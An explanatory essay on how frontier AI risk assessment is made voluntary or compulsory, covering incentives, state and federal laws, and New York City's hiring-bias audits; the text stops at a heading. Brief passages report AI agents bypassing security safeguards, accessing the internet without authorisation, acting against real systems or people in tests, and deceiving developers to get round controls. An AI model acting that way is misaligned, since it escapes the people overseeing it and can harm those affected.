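A public promise can still have legal consequences, as in the deception suits that American states have brought against OpenAI. But the threat of being sued gives companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. Zach Stein-Perlman told the publication Transformer that the promise companies made at the White House in 2023 to reward people who found faults was so vague that a scheme excluding many faults in the models arguably complied.

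Voluntary commitments don't affect companies that don't make them. If six developers assess their models carefully and a seventh doesn't, a criminal who wants help with a weapon will try the seventh developer's model.

A published assessment can also earn trust it doesn't deserve. Suppose a thorough bias assessment costs $100,000 and a superficial one costs $5,000, and employers can't tell the two reports apart. They will pay the same for either company's product, so the careful company is $95,000 worse off. An auditor with a reputation to lose can help, but only if employers know how much the auditor was allowed to examine. Fergusson thought the leading AI companies had "the trappings" of responsible development without much of the follow-through.

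### Two developers and one temptation

Competition makes most of these problems worse. Suppose two developers are about to release rival models, and each can assess its model thoroughly or skip most of the work and release sooner. The numbers are invented profits, with developer A's first.

| | B assesses | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A assesses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to assess their systems. If B assesses, A gets 3 points by assessing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by assessing and 2 by skipping. Skipping therefore gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had assessed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, describes each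 company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

A penalty makes assessing the better choice if its expected cost is more than 1. If an authority catches 20% of the developers that skip, the fine *F* has to satisfy

0.2 × *F* > 1

so it must be more than 5. With a fine of 6, skipping costs an extra 1.2 on average. It then pays 2.8 if the rival assesses and 0.8 if the rival skips, while assessing pays 3 and 1. But a fine of 6 is more than the 4 that a developer can earn by skipping, so a company with no other assets couldn't pay it. Catching more offenders would help. If the authority caught half of them, any fine above 2 would be enough.

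The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A assesses and gets 1, while B skips assessment and gets 4.

The game leaves out several things that might make a penalty unnecessary. Customers may pay more for a model they believe is safe, and a developer caught skipping an assessment may lose its reputation. But if customers discover only one skipped assessment in five, the damage to the developer's reputation has to be worth more than 5 to deter skipping, just like the fine.

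Developers also compete over many releases. Suppose each assesses thoroughly until it finds out that the other has skipped an assessment, and then skips every time. A developer that skips gains 1 immediately but, if its rival finds out, loses 1 on every later release. If the rival always finds out, assessing is worthwhile as long as a developer values each release at least half as much as the one before it. If the chance of discovery is 20%, it has to value each release at least five-sixths as much. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the race will value later releases much less than that.

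The two could agree to both assess their AI systems, but Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Staff pressure may be more effective, because employees know things that customers don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

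### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No actual or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

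Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Anthropic's decision is therefore the better example of voluntary restraint. In terms of the game, Anthropic chose the less advantageous option without a fine to compel it. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

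The delay may give everyone else much less than six extra weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November.

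Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI accelerates AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has more effect than the pretraining delay because it repeats with every new model.

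These estimates depend on a highly uncertain forecast, and they measure only speed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The figure of two to three days also doesn't include what Anthropic loses by delaying. Still, the estimates suggest that the length of a pause in training is a poor measure of how much extra time society gets to prepare.

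A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could distinguish a real delay from a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake one. The embedded evaluators might be able to check, but for now the public mostly has to trust Anthropic. No rule stops the company from ending the delay early, or a competitor from using the six weeks to catch up.

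### What voluntary assessment does better

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect almost two years after Anthropic's policy, and its power to fine developers for breaking them began a year after that.

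Companies can also correct their mistakes sooner than legislatures can. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for models that were essentially chatbots, while today's models use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. If a legislature had copied the 2023 thresholds into law, developers might now be legally required to answer questions that the available tests can't settle. When its rules are voluntary, a developer can improve a bad test or add a new one as soon as its researchers think of it, though it can also weaken its promises.

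Regulators can learn from these experiments before they set any rules. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments gave policymakers prototypes to study. This has largely happened. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. This is probably the best-supported defense of voluntary assessment, but it justifies the practice mainly as preparation for law. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing couldn't be relied on indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be needed.

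Voluntary commitments can also cross borders more easily than laws. Schwab and colleagues point out that most governments can't license or tax the companies that build frontier models. But if a developer makes a model safer before release, users in every country benefit. EU law may not reach as far, because a developer can sell one model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers. Schwab and colleagues also cite the view that voluntary commitments can gradually become shared standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

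Finally, a company may be more candid when it can't lose a licence over what it reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. A company asking an authority for permission to release a model would have a strong reason not to admit this. In July 2026 two frontier developers published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The UK AI Security Institute did the same, recording 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

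These examples show that companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts, but they don't show that a legal duty would make companies publish fewer. Voluntary disclosure can also be risky for companies. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies partly on OpenAI's alleged admissions about losing control of agents. A law could encourage frankness by limiting how the state may use what companies report.

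### Lessons from nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators are the best-known example of self-regulation that worked. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, which makes it easier for staff to be frank, but chief executives know how their plants compare with others.

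In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) credits this peer pressure with much of the improvement in safety that followed. The title refers to the operators' shared fear that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the institute caused.

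Peer pressure didn't always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board, and senior executives left. Rees argues that self-regulation depended on a regulator in the background that could close a plant.

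The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was much less successful. American manufacturers adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but at first nobody independently checked whether they did, and the programme had no effective way to punish those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The industry later made independent certification compulsory for members.

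Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and a disaster at one would hurt the others. Amodei made a similar point after the Hugging Face break-in, when he urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. But most American nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without losing customers to one another. AI developers can't count on that. The nuclear institute's inspectors also had a regulator behind them that could close a plant. The auditors whom developers are to hire under the September 2026 White House accord have no such regulator, although the government showed in June that it could use export controls to take a model off the market.

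## How is assessment given legal force?

A government can give an assessment some legal force without the power to shut a developer down. The mildest method leaves the assessment voluntary and penalises a company only for misleading people about it. Some American states go further and require developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Massachusetts may also require outsiders to evaluate the models, and some federal proposals would let an authority stop a release.

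### Holding a company to its word

If the company selling the screening software stops doing yearly bias tests but still advertises them, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions, but not that the software was biased.

This duty is narrow, since a company that promises nothing can't break it. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that bars the company from repeating the conduct. It can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order.

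State penalties can be harsher. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and one marketing campaign can contain many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

The FTC began investigating frontier developers in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, and people at other AI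 companies received similar demands.

A subpoena can force a company to hand over emails and test results that outsiders would never see under a voluntary commitment, though it isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

A contract can create a more precise duty. An employer buying the screening software could require the selection rate for women to stay above 80% of the rate for men, and demand a refund if it doesn't. The employer would have to enforce this itself, and might not bother if it was happy with the people it hired. A government can also set conditions for the AI it buys. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. But a developer that doesn't want the contract can ignore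 the conditions.

In negligence cases, voluntary standards are evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. In the 1932 case of the *T.J. Hooper*, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. An AI developer whose precautions matched its competitors' could likewise be liable for damages if the whole industry had been careless.

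Legislators wrote all these laws with other industries in mind. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare relying on them to the shortcuts programmers take to finish a product on time, which make each new feature harder to add until the team has to rebuild the foundations. They want Congress to rebuild the foundations of technology law and set up a new expert agency. The Johnson & Johnson case shows that an old law can still be expensive to break, but none of these laws requires a frontier developer to test a model.

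### Turning a safety framework into a legal duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has required the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would be exempt from them.

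A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them and reduces the risks. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of model weights, and internal use of the models. The developer still chooses the thresholds, but breaking its own framework is now illegal.

A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause as long as it explained why.

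The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, including a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A large developer that published its report three weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, could now face a penalty. But a developer can comply by publishing the report at the same time as the model, which leaves nobody time to object before deployment.

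Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

SB 53 requires developers to report only some incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report harm from such a risk. They must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if these cause death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

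The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so a developer would probably have to report a similar attack only if its agents had deceived it in this way. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that caused harm. This spares developers from reporting minor faults, but the state may not learn about near misses that would help it prevent more serious incidents.

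### Who checks that the developer complied?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the thinking behind SB 53. If governments write detailed rules too soon, they may lock in bad ones, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and makes them disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

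SB 53 does much more to require disclosure than to verify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports but gives it no power to inspect developers or test models. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

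The law's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to being fired, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. An engineer on another team who reported the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

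### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 largely copy California's law. In all three, developers write their own frameworks and the state can enforce them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
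| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement every two years and help pay for a new oversight office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A developer only has to file the statement and pay its share, although the rule sounds like a licence. If it doesn't, the office can fine it $1,000 a day and collect the unpaid share.

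The office may matter more in the long run, because it can add reporting and publication duties without new legislation. It is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising banks and insurers.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it. Still, an auditor can find out whether a test took place, which a reader of the published summary can't.

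California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. An early version of California's SB 53 would have delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Trade groups including NetChoice opposed an Illinois audit bill on similar grounds, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls their argument weak. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

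Auditors have little basis for judging whether a model is safe, as the trade groups say. But checking whether a company followed its own written procedure is much easier, and Illinois gives auditors until 2028 to prepare.

### Small penalties for large companies

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. The EU's limit of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion if revenue stayed at that level for a year. Even for a developer that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

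Earlier versions of these laws set much higher maximum penalties. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that needed $500 million of computing, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53 started with a maximum of $10 million, and the RAISE Act with $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

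If a developer has a one in five chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty outweighs only gains of less than $200,000. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but SB 53 leaves open whether a developer that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or one for each day.

A breach could have larger consequences than the fine. SB 53 doesn't shield a developer from other laws, so a breach of its framework could become evidence in a negligence or deception case, where the $1 million limit doesn't apply. Customers and recruits might also leave. These consequences depend on someone finding the breach, so the lack of routine checks in California and New York is a more serious problem than the size of the fine.

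None of the three laws helps the applicant rejected by the screening software, because the software isn't a frontier model and a job rejection isn't a catastrophe under these laws.

### Requiring an independent evaluation

Massachusetts may require outsiders to assess AI models as well as developers' compliance. The state Senate attached AI rules to an economic development bill and passed it on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

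An amendment in Massachusetts *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risk at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover any model used internally that was much more capable than those already released. It would also have to give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

An independent evaluator would then assess the danger from the developer's models at least every 120 days. The evaluator would:

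- have access to the most capable models and to unredacted documents
- examine whether the models could automate AI research
- review the developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were justified
- state whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions
- publish its own report within 30 days of giving it to the developer.

A separate auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. If a framework required only one easy test of hacking ability, the auditor would confirm that the developer had run it, while the evaluator could point out that the test was too easy.

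The evaluator couldn't depend on the developer financially or take instructions from it. But the developer could still pay the evaluator's fee, as long as the amount didn't depend on the result. Because there would be at least three evaluations a year, an evaluator might soften its criticism in the hope of being hired again. To counter this, the amendment would have the Attorney General set qualifications, look for other sources of funding and possibly publish ratings of evaluators.

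The evaluation also wouldn't have to come before release. A developer could release a model the day after one evaluation, and the next might not be due for almost four months. The developer could keep selling the model even if the evaluator considered it dangerous. The amendment adds no penalty for missing an evaluation, so any penalty would depend on the rest of the bill.

Anthropic and OpenAI took different sides on Massachusetts's AI safety rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026). Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the rules could cause confusion. That concern is reasonable if every state invents its own evaluation, but confusion would be much less of a problem if other states accepted the same evaluator's report.

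The provision may never become law. The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed a version of the bill with no rules on frontier AI, by 148 to 2, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes the bill as still stuck in early December. The bill will lapse if the chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

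### Letting a government stop a release

A US Senate draft would go further than any of the state laws by letting the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters reported in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a decision to block a release in federal court.

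Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the commerce committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) are leading the talks. As of September, they hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

Blocking a model's release would cost its developer much more than a $1 million penalty. If a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's revenue, a 30-day block would cost the company about $550 million at its third-quarter rate. A power to block would therefore give developers a strong reason to produce convincing evidence before the planned release date. It would also give them a strong reason to hide bad results, so the authority would need its own tests or trustworthy outsiders.

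The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, is closer to the Illinois approach. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says it would require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent organisations to check their governance and precautions continuously. An official in the Department of Commerce would license these organisations and write the detailed rules. Licensing would address some of the concern about unqualified auditors.

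The bill belongs to a wider plan called the Great American AI Act. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center points out that the American plan makes independent assessment compulsory, whereas the EU relies on the manufacturer's own declaration. The EU does rely on self-declaration for hiring software, but less so for frontier models, since its Code of Practice often requires outside evaluation.

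The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses another model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers must join this private body, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises it. An AI version could pay for good technical staff and act faster than Congress, but it could also become too friendly to the companies that fund it unless the supervising agency was willing to overrule it.

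The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, a developer couldn't avoid the tests by keeping a model in-house.

Amodei's plan, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would apply even earlier, because the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. He also proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. He opposes a general pause, but a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

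### Objections to compulsory assessment

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. As with licensing, an established company could bear the costs more easily, and Anthropic would have a lot of influence over any agency that relied on its expertise.

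The charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. A government that decided who could train a powerful model might well favour the established companies. But the waiting period would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, giving its rivals time to catch up. Keeping the state laws' exemption for smaller developers would also reduce the risk of capture.

Trump has taken both sides on AI regulation. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A bill letting the government block a model would be hard to reconcile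 with the second statement, and would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. In December 2026, Britain's business secretary argued against compulsory testing. Without it, the AI Security Institute will continue to depend on developers' cooperation.

Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's ability to punish AI companies already has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected speech at risk. An official could, for example, call a chatbot unsafe because of its political answers. This is a good argument against a vague power to block models, but it also supports replacing the present arrangement with a clear law. At present the government can use tools that legislators didn't design for judging model safety, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. A law could list the dangers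 that justify a block, set a deadline for the decision and guarantee a quick appeal.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that frontier developers shouldn't have to manage the risks alone. The example of the screening software supports this view, because even the strictest federal proposal would probably not cover it, and the employer and an employment regulator are best placed to notice that it rejects too many women.

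### Should federal law override state law?

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A federal executive order in December 2025 already sought to weaken them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress can override one directly, although a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

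Supporters of an override argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules for a model it offers nationwide. However, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws so far as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI welcomes them as the basis for a national standard built up from state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism". GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. Massachusetts would test this arrangement, because its evaluations go well beyond what the other states require.

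Congress could also reduce duplication without overriding state law. California can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions. If these states accepted a federal rule, a developer would file one report instead of several.

California has taken the opposite position toward its own cities and counties. SB 53 overrides any rule they have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

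If Congress overrode state AI laws, the harm to the public would depend on what replaced them. Losing the state laws would matter less if Congress required independent tests and allowed the government to block dangerous models. If it copied SB 53 and overrode everything else, Illinois would lose its audits before the first one took place. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, so a federal law based on that duty may be the easiest to pass. If Congress set a national minimum and let states add to it, states could keep stronger rules, but developers would still face some differences between states.

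## Does a legal duty produce real assessments?

The American laws on frontier models are too new to show how companies behave when assessment is mandatory, and the EU's rules for hiring software don't start until December 2027. Three older duties are better evidence. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decisions since 2020, and EU privacy law has required assessments of risky data processing since 2018. All three have produced some genuine assessments, but outsiders often can't tell whether a missing assessment breaks the law.

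### New York City's bias audit

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out how the department applies the law. An employer can't use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires the employer to tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

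The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The screening software selects 30% of men and 20% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. This is below the four-fifths (0.8) guideline, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can publish the figure and keep using the software, although it may still face a discrimination claim.

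If a tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43. The published audit would contain only the first ratio.

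Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation concerns a system, an applicant or a job advertisement.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In autumn 2023 the students checked 391 employers. The search yielded 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

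The other 373 employers in the sample hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have been waiting for an auditor or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. An employer could also have decided that its tool was outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

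Two employers could therefore buy the same screening software, and only one would need an audit, because the other could say its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Applicants can't see how recruiters weigh the score, and they have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't apply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

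Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Assuming that only employers with a duty to publish did so, the 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law applied to 20 of the 391 employers, and 9% if it applied to 200. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched within months of the law taking effect. But a search lasting more than a year, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), also found few audits. By November 2024 it had found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

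The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and analysed public comments on the draft rules. Industry wanted to keep the words "substantially assist", which civil society groups had warned would let employers exempt themselves. Most interviewees liked the law's aims but not its design. One saw it as a bad first attempt that would make later ones better.

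Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. If lawyers expect a discrimination case to cost more than the city's fine, they may advise an employer to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

### What the published audits leave out

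In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their larger set of audits. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women alone. A published figure of 0.67 for women would therefore have been unusual. The tools may treat women fairly well overall, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Some auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. This makes selective publication plausible, but we can't tell from a few interviews how common it is.

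Missing data make even the published figures uncertain. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 200 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate falls to 270 ÷ 1,200, or 22.5%, and the ratio to 0.75. If they are all women whom it selected, the ratio rises to 1.31. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the other applicants, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 was 28%.

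Some audits contained little real evidence. The rules allow test data when an employer doesn't have enough records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. Employers can also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit on a bank's website may reveal little about how that bank uses the tool.

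*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Auditors also struggled to get data from software vendors, which often hold it but have no duties under the law. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed half were women.

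The law has still had some useful effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Auditors said some clients had begun discussing bias seriously for the first time. But nobody can tell from the published audits whether hiring has become fairer.

### How the city checked the audits

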